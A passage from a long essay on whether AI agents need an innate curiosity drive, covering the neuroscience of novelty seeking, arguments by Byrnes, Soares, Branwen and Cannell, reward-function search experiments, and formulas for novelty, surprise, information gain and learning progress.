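A preference for novelty that appeared late would be only weak evidence against innateness, since puberty is innate and takes more than a decade to arrive. Fantz's youngest infants showed no preference, but they may have lacked the eyesight or memory to tell the pictures apart. Ziv and colleagues describe theories in which the brain mechanisms behind curiosity become more specialised with age, so even a hardwired drive might look quite different in a baby and an adult.

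Age of onset can therefore help show whether something was there before learning, but not whether it is a reward. Testing whether it is a reward requires recording from neurons and switching them on and off.

### Mice that prefer a new object to food

Two studies link novelty seeking to the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus. Mehran Ahmadlou, Alexander Heimel and colleagues published the first, on mice, in *Science* in 2021. The mice could move freely between new objects, familiar objects, food and other mice. The experimenters made certain cells in the zona incerta sensitive to light so they could switch them on or off while a mouse was deciding what to do.

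When researchers increased activity in the region, the mice spent more time with new objects and other mice than with familiar objects and food. Neuroscience News' *Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled* reports that when the researchers switched the cells off, the mice investigated less deeply and for less time.

These inhibitory cells receive input from the prefrontal cortex and send output to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps to organise instinctive behaviour. The review *Seeking motivation and reward* explains that switching on either connection increased thorough investigation and switching it off reduced it, but neither affected superficial investigation. A mouse that only sniffs at an object and moves on seems to be using some other circuit.

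The experiment only partly separated novelty seeking from reward seeking. Stimulation didn't make the mice want more food, so it can't have increased their appetite for rewards in general. But it also made them investigate other mice more, and company is itself a reward. The mice also couldn't know that a new object held no food, so they may have been looking for some when they investigated it.

### Monkeys that look for something new

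Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, separated the two much more cleanly. Four monkeys fixed their eyes on a spot at the centre of a screen while a familiar fractal pattern appeared to the left or right. When the spot disappeared, they could look wherever they liked. Looking at one kind of pattern replaced it with a fractal they had never seen, and looking at the other kind replaced it with another familiar one. The same amount of juice arrived 2.65 seconds after the spot disappeared, wherever the monkey looked.

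All four monkeys moved their eyes faster to the patterns that led to something new. Three also did a version of the task in which they chose between the two kinds of pattern, and each preferred the kind that led to something new. The preference was mild, since two of the monkeys chose that kind only about 57% of the time, judging by the trial counts and p-values.

This is better evidence in one respect than the experiments on early news, where the good-news cue was always paired with juice. In this experiment, juice followed new and familiar fractals equally. A learned habit of looking for new things should have faded, but the preference was stable, and the data came from 252 sessions.

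Ogasawara and colleagues recorded from the zona incerta, the lateral habenula, and cells in the substantia nigra that they identified as dopamine neurons by their firing. They counted how many neurons fired differently when something new was present or about to appear, and how many responded differently to unexpected juice than to a cue that meant no juice.

| Region | Neurons recorded | Fired more for novelty | Fired less for novelty | Fired more for juice | Fired less for juice |
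|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zona incerta | 103 | 22 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Lateral habenula | 158 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 81 |
| Dopamine neurons | 32 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

Neurons' responses to novelty did not correlate with their responses to juice in any of these regions. Many of the zona incerta neurons became more active just before the monkey looked at a familiar pattern that would turn into a new one, so they signalled novelty before the monkey saw it.

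The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the zona incerta on one side of the brain. Over 11 sessions in two monkeys, the monkeys' extra speed towards novelty mostly disappeared when the pattern was on the side of the screen opposite the injection, which is the side these neurons mainly respond to. It did not change significantly when the pattern was on the same side as the injection. If the drug had only made the monkeys drowsy or less interested in the task, it should have affected both sides. Sham sessions had no such effect, although the difference between drug and sham sessions was only just significant (p = 0.043).

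Weak electrical stimulation of the zona incerta made monkeys look sooner at patterns on the opposite side, while stimulation just above or below it did not. This shows that the region can move the eyes, but not that the current made novelty more attractive.

### Why the dopamine neurons stayed quiet

Other research has found dopamine responses to novelty. Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues (2007) saw activity in the dopamine regions of the human midbrain when a cue predicted new pictures (*Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*). In a 2023 review, Modirshanechi and colleagues list similar findings in rodents and monkeys, but add that only some dopamine neurons respond to novelty, whereas they all tend to respond to unexpected reward.

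One way to reconcile these results is to treat the dopamine response to a new object as a guess about undiscovered reward, since the object might be good to eat or otherwise useful. Ogasawara and colleagues point out that dopamine neurons do respond to new objects when monkeys still have to learn what the objects are worth. Their own monkeys had learned thoroughly that new fractals never brought extra juice. The guess would have dropped to zero by then, but the monkeys kept looking for new fractals.

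This explanation is plausible, but the experimenters sampled only 32 dopamine neurons. If a tenth of dopamine neurons responded to novelty, a sample of that size would include at most one of them about one time in six. All 32 came from the substantia nigra, and the experimenters did not test the ventral tegmental area, the other main group of dopamine cells in the midbrain.

In people, novelty and reward are harder to separate. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people searched for money in a multi-step task. They explored too much, turning aside to new parts of the environment even when this didn't help. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, how much novelty distracted them depended on how optimistic they were about finding a larger reward.

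### Which region detects novelty, and which acts on it

The zona incerta doesn't seem to detect novelty on its own. Ogasawara and colleagues searched 17 other brain regions for neurons that both responded to new objects and predicted them. They found the most in the lower front part of the temporal lobe, an area that handles object vision and memory. There, 64 of 932 neurons (about 7%) did both, while no other region exceeded about 2%.

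Three further observations suggest that the signal travels from this cortex to the zona incerta. The signal appeared in the cortex tens of milliseconds before it appeared in the zona incerta. Dye injected into the cortex was later found in nerve fibres in the zona incerta. The cortical neurons also carried less information than those in the zona incerta about where the object was and when the eyes would move, as one would expect if the zona incerta converts a judgement about an object into a movement towards it. The zona incerta is strongly connected with the superior colliculus, the midbrain region that directs the eyes.

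A brain-imaging study of two monkeys, *Brain Networks Sensitive to Object Novelty, Value, and Their Combination*, is consistent with this view. New objects and valuable objects activated many of the same cortical areas, but the front of the temporal lobe responded more strongly to novelty than to value.

However, Ogasawara and colleagues did not switch off the temporal cortex, so the evidence for its role comes from timing and anatomy. Older experiments give some reason to doubt that role. Animals with damage to the perirhinal cortex, which is part of this area, have impaired memory for what they have seen but still turn towards new things as before. The information about novelty used in simple orienting must therefore come from somewhere else. An animal might still need the temporal cortex to know that a familiar pattern leads to something new, as the monkey task required.

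### Is the zona incerta specific to novelty?

Recent work suggests that the zona incerta's role is not limited to novelty seeking. In *Demonstrating the ability of GABAergic cells in the zona incerta to modulate motivation*, Korobkova and Dias (2026) trained mice to press a lever for food, with each reward requiring more presses than the last. The mice gave up sooner when the zona incerta's inhibitory cells were suppressed and worked longer when the cells were activated. Suppression did not change how much the mice moved or how much they ate when food was freely available. The cells also responded to plain lights and sounds, and they responded more to a light that the mice had learned to associate with food than to one that predicted nothing.

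The same class of cells is also involved in eating and hunting. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* proposes that the zona incerta drives motivated investigation in general, with hunting as one form of it. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* suggests an even broader role. It found that the cells were active whenever mice moved, whether exploring or doing a task, and that removing them had little effect on how well the mice performed.

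A general movement signal can't easily explain the monkey results. Neurons in the zona incerta distinguished the two kinds of pattern while the monkeys were still looking at the central spot, and silencing the region removed the difference between new and familiar. A movement signal is a more serious possibility for the mouse results. The two studies may also concern different cells. Ahmadlou and colleagues worked on inhibitory cells in the middle of the zona incerta, while many of the monkeys' novelty neurons were towards the back and side, where inhibitory cells are sparse.

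Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024) followed the circuit further downstream in *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior by inhibiting glutamatergic cuneiform neurons*. They found that a connection from the medial zona incerta to a midbrain region that controls locomotion makes mice explore more.

In later work on the brainstem, *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025) gave mice 20 small new objects for two minutes and manipulated the median raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells. Activating one type of cell there made the mice move quickly from object to object. Mice that had learned which arm of a maze held food tried the other arm more often, and mice even approached an object that smelled of fox urine. They also returned to a port where a nose poke switched the cells on,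 so activating the cells was itself rewarding.

Switching these cells off did not reduce exploration, so they can drive it but aren't necessary for it. A separate input to the same nucleus, from the lateral hypothalamus, had the opposite effect and kept mice busy with one object. These results show that structures below the cortex can push an animal towards or away from exploring, but not that the cells involved respond to novelty itself.

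### Does curiosity belong to the cortex?

Byrnes puts every innate drive in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A commenter on his post about the two subsystems asked whether curiosity might be an exception. The commenter suggested that if curiosity is mainly a motive to reduce prediction error, it could arise from how the cortex and neighbouring regions are organised, since they make the predictions.

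In his reply, Byrnes distinguished predictive learning, which he considers uncontroversial in the cortex, from a motive to reduce prediction errors, which he is much less sure people have. Someone with only that motive would spend all day in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. People don't do this, and they look for new things, which increases their errors, but they also dislike being confused. He concluded that people may have a general motive to reduce prediction error that other motives sometimes outweigh, or they may have no such motive.

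He agreed with the reader that signals from the cortex and neighbouring regions feed into the brainstem's calculation of reward. Some circuit must then determine which signals count as good. If that circuit is a connection from one point in the cortex to one point in the brainstem, he said, it is "a little bit arbitrary" whether to assign it to the cortex or the brainstem. In the examples he had seen, it made more sense to group it with the brainstem and hypothalamus.

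This is a fair answer, but it makes his placement hard to refute, because almost any discovery will fit if every connection from cortex to brainstem counts as part of the Steering Subsystem. The clearest counterexample would be a hardwired circuit that made animals seek information and lay entirely in the parts of the brain he says learn from scratch. The network that Bromberg-Martin and Monosov described for seeking information about rewards comes fairly close, because much of it is in the cingulate cortex and striatum. The reader's suggestion is therefore more plausible for that kind of information seeking than for novelty seeking.

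The circuits for novelty fit Byrnes's general scheme quite well. The cortex, which has learned what is familiar, supplies a signal, and an evolutionarily old structure beneath it turns that signal into action. New objects tend to produce larger responses across many brain areas, so a hardwired circuit might detect novelty from the overall level of activity, without access to what the activity represents.

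The details fit less well. The zona incerta is not part of the hypothalamus or brainstem, though it is close to both and outside the cortex and striatum. Its responses also change with learning, though this might only reflect learned changes in its inputs. More seriously, Byrnes's drives work through a reward signal, and the usual reward signal was absent in the monkey experiment.

Novelty may produce a reward that the experimenters didn't record. Mice will poke their noses into a port to activate inhibitory cells in the zona incerta, so activity there can be rewarding. *The zona incerta in control of novelty* (2022), a joint review by the mouse and monkey laboratories, also notes that the region sends strong output to areas that learn the value of actions.

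But the behaviour may not depend on reward. A monkey could learn through prediction alone that a certain pattern comes before a new one, and a hardwired circuit could then turn its eyes towards any pattern that predicts novelty. Byrnes's account allows for this, since he thinks the Steering Subsystem also produces some behaviour directly, such as a mouse's flight from a bird. Silencing one side of the brain removed the preference only on the opposite side of the screen, which slightly favours this explanation, because a new fractal should be equally rewarding wherever it appears. If it is correct, monkeys have an innate bias towards novelty that affects what they see and therefore what they learn, but this bias fails the three-part test for a curiosity drive because it has no reward term.

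Byrnes is therefore probably right that the part of the circuit that drives an animal towards new things lies below the cortex. Nobody has yet shown that this part works through reward.

### One drive or several

The evidence points to several drives. Monkeys want early news about their juice, which reduces uncertainty, but they also want to see new fractals, which add something unknown. Dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of early news but, as far as anyone could tell, not to that of a new fractal. In *Curiosity*, Monosov (2024), whose laboratory has studied both behaviours, likewise distinguishes exploring new objects from seeking information to reduce uncertainty.

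Novelty seeking may be more than one thing. Mice have a circuit that affects thorough investigation but not casual sniffing. In a large sample of rats, Hughson, Horvath and colleagues (2019) found that two tendencies many people would call curiosity vary independently: how much a rat runs about when put in a new place, and how strongly it chooses a new place over a familiar one. Animals also sometimes avoid new things, and in mice this avoidance has its own dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum.

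These systems share the temporal cortex, the amygdala and the zona incerta, which are active both when an animal orients to something new and when it chooses an action that will bring something new. A single drive with several outputs could explain that overlap, but it would less easily explain the difference in dopamine responses, or why Harlow's monkeys kept returning to puzzles that were neither new nor a source of news about food. The "curiosity drive" in Byrnes's table therefore probably covers at least two mechanisms, and a design that copied only the attraction to new objects would leave out the desire for early news.

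## Deciding whether a design needs an innate drive, and for how long

Animals have one or more innate curiosity drives, but that doesn't settle whether a machine needs one. Byrnes thinks a machine does need one when it starts learning. His solar-cell designer can look for information because it expects the information to help, but an AGI at the start of training doesn't yet know which facts would help or that there is anything to find. Byrnes calls this a bootstrapping issue and thinks the hardwired reward system has to point the learner in useful directions until it is past this stage.

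How strong this argument is depends on how rarely a beginner would come across a reward by accident.

### A corridor of twenty steps

Imagine a corridor with 20 steps and two possible actions at each, one that moves the agent forward and one that sends it back to the start. The correct action at each step never changes, and the only reward is +1 at the far end.

An agent that acts at random gets through with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until it does, every reward is zero. If its value estimates also start at zero, the reward prediction error after every action is

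δ = 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0

so a million failures teach it nothing about how to act. Even the first success teaches it little if it updates one step at a time, because only the value of the last position goes up. It would then need about half a million more attempts to reach that position again by chance. Algorithms that replay a success or spread the credit along the whole path avoid this second wait, but not the first. A corridor of 30 steps would take about a billion attempts.

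Now suppose the agent also gets a bonus for reaching positions it has rarely visited. It reaches the first new position after about two attempts, the bonus makes δ positive, and it learns which action led there. It then does the same at the next step, so it only has to guess one action at a time. With a perfect memory, it would guess wrong at most once per step and finish by its 21st attempt. A real learning algorithm might need to repeat each lesson a hundred times, which would still take only about 2,000 attempts.

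An agent that already knows the corridor needs no bonus, since it can walk straight to the reward. An agent that has never seen this corridor but understands corridors in general doesn't need one either. If it suspects that the exit is worth reaching and remembers which actions failed, it will finish after 11 attempts on average, because about half of its guesses will be right the first time. It looks for information only because it wants the reward at the end.

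The bootstrapping argument is therefore correct about a beginner whose only reward is distant, but such a beginner doesn't necessarily need a curiosity drive. A programmer could give the agent a fixed rule to try any action it hasn't yet tried in its current position, show it a recording of a successful run, or give it a small reward for every step forward. Any of these would solve the corridor task. They are harder to provide for an AGI that has to learn about the whole world, because nobody can list the steps in advance. This is the best reason to prefer a general drive.

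### The chess queen

A reader of Byrnes's work objected to switching curiosity off. The reader argued that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might overlook a fire hose while trying to rescue someone from a burning house.

Byrnes replied with an analogy to AlphaZero, which plays superb chess without an innate drive to protect its queen. Someone might insist that a chess program needs such a drive, because losing the queen is usually disastrous and the program might not learn to protect it in every situation, but AlphaZero protects its queen when that helps it win. Likewise, Byrnes argued, a smart enough AI can notice that it is missing important information and correct the problem, because its goal is to save the person in the house.

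This is a good argument about capable agents, but it is harder to reconcile with the other half of Byrnes's position, because AlphaZero also started from scratch and had no curiosity reward. It could do without one because chess games end, and in self-play one side gets a reward unless the game is a draw. AlphaZero's search does favor moves it has seldom tried, but this is a rule in the search, not a term in the reward function. So starting from scratch makes a curiosity drive necessary only if the reward is also rare.

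### Doing the work of curiosity without the drive

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguishes three meanings of curiosity that he thinks people confuse: something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution used to produce useful behavior, and the useful behavior itself. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably need the behavior, such as noticing when it is surprised and investigating until it understands why. That doesn't mean it will have the drive or care about discovery as people do.

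Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky describe the alternative to an innate drive in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence. An agent can estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out. Suppose one odd-looking patch of ground in 200 hides something worth 100 hours of work. Digging up a patch is then worth half an hour of work on average, so the agent should dig if it takes ten minutes and walk on if it takes an hour.

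Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can allow for discoveries with unpredictable payoffs by calculation, even though a curiosity drive might seem better suited to them. The agent can learn from past cases how often apparently useless investigations turn out to be useful, and set aside time for them accordingly. They think this would work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science and leaves many students bored by the physics of lightning. They also expect that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with such a calculation if it could. In that case, the AI as well as its developers would decide how long the drive lasts.

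An experienced agent can get the figure of one patch in 200 from its own digging or from other people's records, but a beginner has neither. One commenter on Soares's post raised this objection, agreeing that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behavior but asking, "but how do you get there?" Soares and Yudkowsky don't really answer this, because they are writing about what a superintelligence would want. Their position is compatible with Byrnes's, and they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop lasting instincts about information.

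### Branwen's case against needing the drive at all

The writer Gwern Branwen goes further in a comment on Soares's post. In his view, curiosity is like any other capability in deep learning, and agents learn it if it increases their reward and not otherwise. For curiosity to increase reward, the environment must be unpredictable enough that there is something to learn, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The agent must also be able to remember and use what it finds, and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of finding it.

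Branwen thinks animals need curiosity and play mainly because they can't copy what other animals have learned. A kitten has to practise pouncing because an adult cat's skill can't be copied into its brain. A robot cat could start with the trained network of earlier robot cats and adjust to its new body in seconds or minutes. If that adjustment weren't enough, the whole population of robots could pool their experience.

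This argument is strong for the thousandth robot cat but weaker for the first, because the first cat's network still has to learn from something. Branwen suggests several sources, and the corridor shows how much a network can learn from some of them.

One is a large population of agents that explore at random. If 1,048,576 agents each made one attempt at the 20-step corridor, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through, and the others could then copy it. Pooling experience this way lets a developer manage with rarer rewards, but the difficulty grows just as fast with the corridor's length, since every ten extra steps would require about a thousand times as many agents.

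Another is posterior sampling. Each agent picks one hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by how plausible it is given the evidence so far, and acts as if it were true. Branwen compares such agents to fanatics, with everyone else learning from their successes and failures. In the corridor, a hypothesis would be a complete list of 20 correct actions. An agent that follows its list until it fails has learned the correct action at that step, and all later lists will include it. If the agents go one at a time, the population gets through after 11 attempts on average, with no reward for information. This is a counterexample to the claim that a beginner must have a curiosity drive. However, the agents need to begin with a suitable set of hypotheses, including that there is a reward at the end. A cortex that learns from scratch, as Byrnes describes it, starts without any such hypotheses.

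Branwen's last suggestion is that an AI may not need to explore much itself if it learns from human data. People have recorded an enormous amount of their own exploration, including hundreds of thousands of years of video. Learning from human data is probably the most important exception in practice, because the best current systems begin this way. But it doesn't show that intelligence can arise without curiosity, since the people who produced the data were curious.

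### Cannell's case for requiring it

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, thinks an AGI almost has to have curiosity or something close to it. In discussions with Byrnes, he argued that the real world doesn't provide a score the way a video game does, so a learner needs a motive of its own. Hunger, thirst and similar drives can't supply that motive because they are quickly satisfied, and a baby that has just been fed still has a lot to learn.

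Cannell's main candidate is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Alexander Klyubin and colleagues, defines it as the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. When no chance is involved, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach and tell apart eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while one locked in a single room with nothing to do has 0.

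In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell treats curiosity as a subgoal of empowerment, because an agent that predicts the world better can control it better. But he notes that an untrained agent can't predict what its actions will do, so it can't tell which situations would give it more control. It has to explore first, so he concludes that curiosity can be an effective objective in its own right.

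Byrnes raises the same difficulty in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, arguing that infants can't realistically calculate which actions will lead to empowerment. Cannell disagrees and thinks a general mechanism for seeking control operates from infancy, but he mostly agrees that curiosity, in the sense of valuing information, is innate. So although they disagree about how many other drives people have, they largely agree that a beginner needs innate curiosity.

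Cannell's description of an untrained AGI weakens the claim that the drive is required. He writes that its first actions might be random or come from simpler mechanisms such as human training data. If human data can guide an agent until it can make predictions, a curiosity reward may only speed up learning. His argument from the lack of a score also doesn't apply to the many kinds of work for which developers can give an AI a score.

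### What searches over reward functions found

Byrnes strongly expects that if engineers searched over reward functions the way evolution did, the winning AGI's reward function would include a curiosity term. He doubts anyone will build AGI this way, and expects programmers to write the term by hand. But researchers have run small versions of this search, in which an outer loop tries many reward functions and an agent learns from each one in an inner loop.

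Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), scored each reward function by how much food the agent ate in its lifetime. In their first experiment, the agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes. It had to open a closed box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly more rewarding than other things a hungry agent could do. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes, learned the way between them, and were ready when the food appeared.

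This fails the three-part test for curiosity, although it looks similar, because the reward depends on the state of the boxes and not on what the agent knows. Opening a box is as rewarding the thousandth time as the first. The search found a specific drive to play with boxes, which is closer to Byrnes's proposed drive to attend to people and language than to curiosity.

The boxes experiment also produced a simple alternative to a drive. The best of the rewards that depended only on eating gave a small penalty, such as −0.01, for every hungry step. The agent's value estimates started near zero, so actions it had tried soon looked worse than untried ones, which led it to explore efficiently. This optimism about untried actions fades as the agent learns their true values, so it is less useful if the world changes later.

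The second experiment did produce a curiosity term. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only when they were in the same place. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward function could contain a term for eating and a term equal to 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird had last taken the same action in the same place. An action last taken two steps earlier scored 0.5, and one last taken 100 steps earlier scored 0.99.

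| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. It planned every move from a learned model that did not track where the bird had already looked, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The extra reward term made it move on. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could narrow down where the worm was, and might do well with only the reward for eating.

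This result supports including a curiosity term but counts against switching it off. The bird needs to explore all its life, even with practice, because the bird's model can't represent what it is missing. Byrnes's claim that the drive is temporary therefore assumes an agent that can track what it doesn't know. The experiment is limited evidence about evolution because the search could choose only between eating and recency, and the experimenters had picked the recency term because they expected it to help.

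Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched a much larger space. They built curiosity rewards from basic operations such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures, with at most seven operations per program. This gave about 52,000 distinct programs, of which they tried 26,000. The best program used five operations. It trained a network to guess the agent's action from what the agent saw, and gave a reward when the guess changed sharply from one moment to the next.

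However, in this phase Alet and colleagues scored each program by how many different grid squares the agent visited. This selected directly for exploration, so the search's success doesn't show that selection for food or survival would produce a curiosity term.

In a later phase of their study, Alet and colleagues searched 2,500 formulas for combining a curiosity reward with the task reward in a game about landing a spacecraft. The best formula started with only the curiosity reward and shifted steadily to almost only the task reward by the end of the agent's life. They had not built in any assumption that curiosity should be temporary, so the result gives some independent support to Byrnes's view that it matters most early on, although it comes from a single simple game.

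They then tried the 16 best curiosity programs on two simulated robots. On the four-legged robot, the programs' average score was between about 68 and 80, while agents that received a constant or random number instead of a curiosity reward averaged between −95 and −40. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of curiosity. All the agents used the landing game's formula, which multiplies the task reward by nearly zero at the start, so agents without a curiosity reward had almost nothing to learn from early on. An ordinary agent would have had the full task reward from the beginning.

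Together, the searches make it plausible that evolution would select a curiosity term in an agent with limited memory and rare rewards. They also show that evolution might select a more specific drive instead.

### Games without instructions

Present AI systems can be used to test learners that don't start from scratch. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small games that come with no instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. Like the corridor, the games are meant to be too hard to win by luck, so the foundation ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they never beat a level beyond the introductory one.

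People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. A few months earlier, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reported that a program could do much better than the language models of the time on a preview of the games. The program explored by following a written procedure, like the rule about untried actions in the corridor. It systematically tracked the states it had reached and used simple visual cues to decide what to try first.

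In November 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

If that score reflects exploration rather than practice on similar games, a system that begins with human text can learn to explore places it has never seen. That would fit Branwen's argument about human data and Byrnes's view that capable agents can seek information as a means to an end. The scoring also favors this kind of information seeking, since unnecessary actions lower the score. But the score is very weak evidence about the bootstrapping argument, because a model trained on human text has already learned about games, puzzles and experiments before it plays.

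It also doesn't show that the model was trained without a curiosity reward. OpenAI hasn't published all the rewards it uses in training, and a bonus for exploring could be among them. Someone with the full list could check quickly. The company may also have trained the model on many similar games. ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. If the model learned to explore by winning thousands of practice games, it is an example of Branwen's claim that curiosity appears where it is useful.

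### A procedure for deciding

A developer can decide most of this by measurement, starting before any training with the new reward.

1. Run the starting agent, with whatever random exploration the design already has, and count how often it reaches a reward. If it never does in 10,000 attempts, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Compare this with the number of attempts the project can afford. An agent that will reach the reward thousands of times by accident, as AlphaZero did, doesn't need a curiosity drive to get started.

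2. If rewards are too rare, look for something else that could get the agent to them. It could be human data, a smaller reward for partial progress, easier versions of the task, optimistic starting values, or a rule for trying new actions. These are usually easier to control than a drive, and they leave no permanent taste for novelty that might compete with what people want from the system. A design that has to learn from scratch about an open-ended world will probably run out of such substitutes, and should then have the drive.

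3. Check whether the agent can represent what it doesn't know. Hide something useful in one of several places, let the agent search some of them, and see whether it goes to the others next. An agent that keeps returning to places it has already checked has the same limitation as the bird. It needs either a better memory or a drive that stays on.

4. Train several agents with the curiosity term and several without it, giving both groups the full task reward and the same amount of computing. Judge them on tasks that depend on things they could have discovered earlier. If the agents without the term do as well, leave it out.

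5. To find out whether the drive can go, remove it from a copy of the trained agent and keep training the copy on its ordinary rewards. The copy will go on exploring for a while in any case, because its value function still rates new things highly. The test has to last until those values have had time to change, and it should include environments the agent has never seen. How quickly to reduce the bonus is a separate question about training.

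Several results would suggest that it is too early to switch the drive off:

- The copy does as well as the original on familiar tasks but stops investigating when it meets a new tool or a new subject.
- It repeats an action that has stopped working and doesn't try to find out why.
- Before the change, the agent spent as much effort on useless information as on useful information. This suggests that the bonus was producing the behavior, and that the agent hadn't yet learned what information is worth.
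- The original keeps finding new ways to earn ordinary rewards, and the copy doesn't.
- The copy performs well at first and then slowly gets worse, because its habit of inquiry is fading and its ordinary rewards are too rare to maintain it.

If any of these happens, the developer should restore the term and repeat the test after more training. An agent like the bird may never pass, even with more training, because the problem is its memory.

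## Choosing what the drive should reward

A developer who includes a curiosity drive must write a formula for it. The animal experiments suggest more than one, since monkeys seek both early information and new pictures. Engineers mostly choose among four quantities: novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress. Agents that seek different quantities can behave very differently, especially where part of the world is random, even though the four terms have similar everyday meanings.

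### Four quantities and their formulas

Novelty is how rarely the agent has met a state before. Berlyne was writing about it as a cause of exploration as early as 1950. The simplest measure is the count bonus

1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the present visit. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, instead measure novelty relative to everything else the agent has seen:

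novelty = −log₂ p(s), where p(s) = (C(s) + 1) / (t + n)

Here C(s) is the number of earlier visits to s, t is the number of visits to all states so far, and n is the number of states. The paper uses natural logarithms, but the values below use base 2, which gives bits. In an environment of 11 states, a state that accounts for all 5 of the agent's visits so far has a novelty of about 1.4 bits, while one that accounts for 5 of 500 visits has a novelty of about 6.4 bits. The count bonus would be the same in both cases. It eventually makes any state dull if the agent keeps returning, whereas under the relative measure a state becomes duller only if it takes up a growing share of the agent's visits.

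Surprise is how improbable an observation was under the agent's predictions:

surprise = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability the agent gave to reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. An event that the agent thought had a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one it thought had a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. In their 2023 review, Modirshanechi and colleagues credit the idea that violated expectations cause curiosity to psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s, including Donald Hebb.

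Novelty and surprise usually, but not always, occur together. In an example from Xu and colleagues, you come home and find an empty space where the fridge was, because your roommate has sent it for repair. The kitchen looks new, and you are surprised. If you had known that someone was coming for the fridge, the kitchen would look just as new but wouldn't surprise you. The 2023 review has a more abstract example with two sequences of letters. One repeats AAAB forever, and the other is random, with 75% A and 25% B. B makes up a quarter of the letters in both, so its relative novelty is 2 bits in both. But someone who has learned the repeating pattern can predict every B, so the surprise of a B is 0 bits in that sequence and still 2 bits in the random one.

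Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If h stands for the hypotheses the agent is considering and o for the observation, then

information gain = Σ p(h | o) log₂ [p(h | o) / p(h)]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. For each one, the agent compares its probability after the observation with its probability before, and then it averages the results using the new probabilities. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the gain is 0.

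An agent can't know this number before it looks, so it has to plan with the expected gain. This equals the average surprise the agent expects, minus the average surprise it would still expect if it knew which hypothesis was true. The subtracted part is pure chance, which learning can't reduce.

Berlyne's idea that people want to reduce uncertainty is one psychological source of this measure. Another is the information-gap theory, published in 1994 by the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein, which holds that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Knowing a little can make them more curious because it exposes new questions, and knowing more eventually satisfies them. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* describes this relationship as an inverted U, with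 curiosity highest at intermediate uncertainty. However, the formula doesn't account for what the agent wants to know. A bit about the shape of a cloud counts as much as a bit about the cause of a disease, so information gain alone doesn't solve Byrnes's problem of an agent that studies clouds forever.

Learning progress is how fast the agent's prediction errors are falling:

learning progress = average error earlier − average error recently

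Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s that a curious program should be rewarded for improving its predictions, not for its prediction errors. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer developed the idea for robots that choose their own activities, and *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces the psychological theory of learning progress back to this work. Learning progress and information gain both disappear once there is nothing left to learn. An agent calculates information gain from its beliefs, but it calculates learning progress from its results, so it can measure learning progress without listing any hypotheses.

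### The noisy-TV problem

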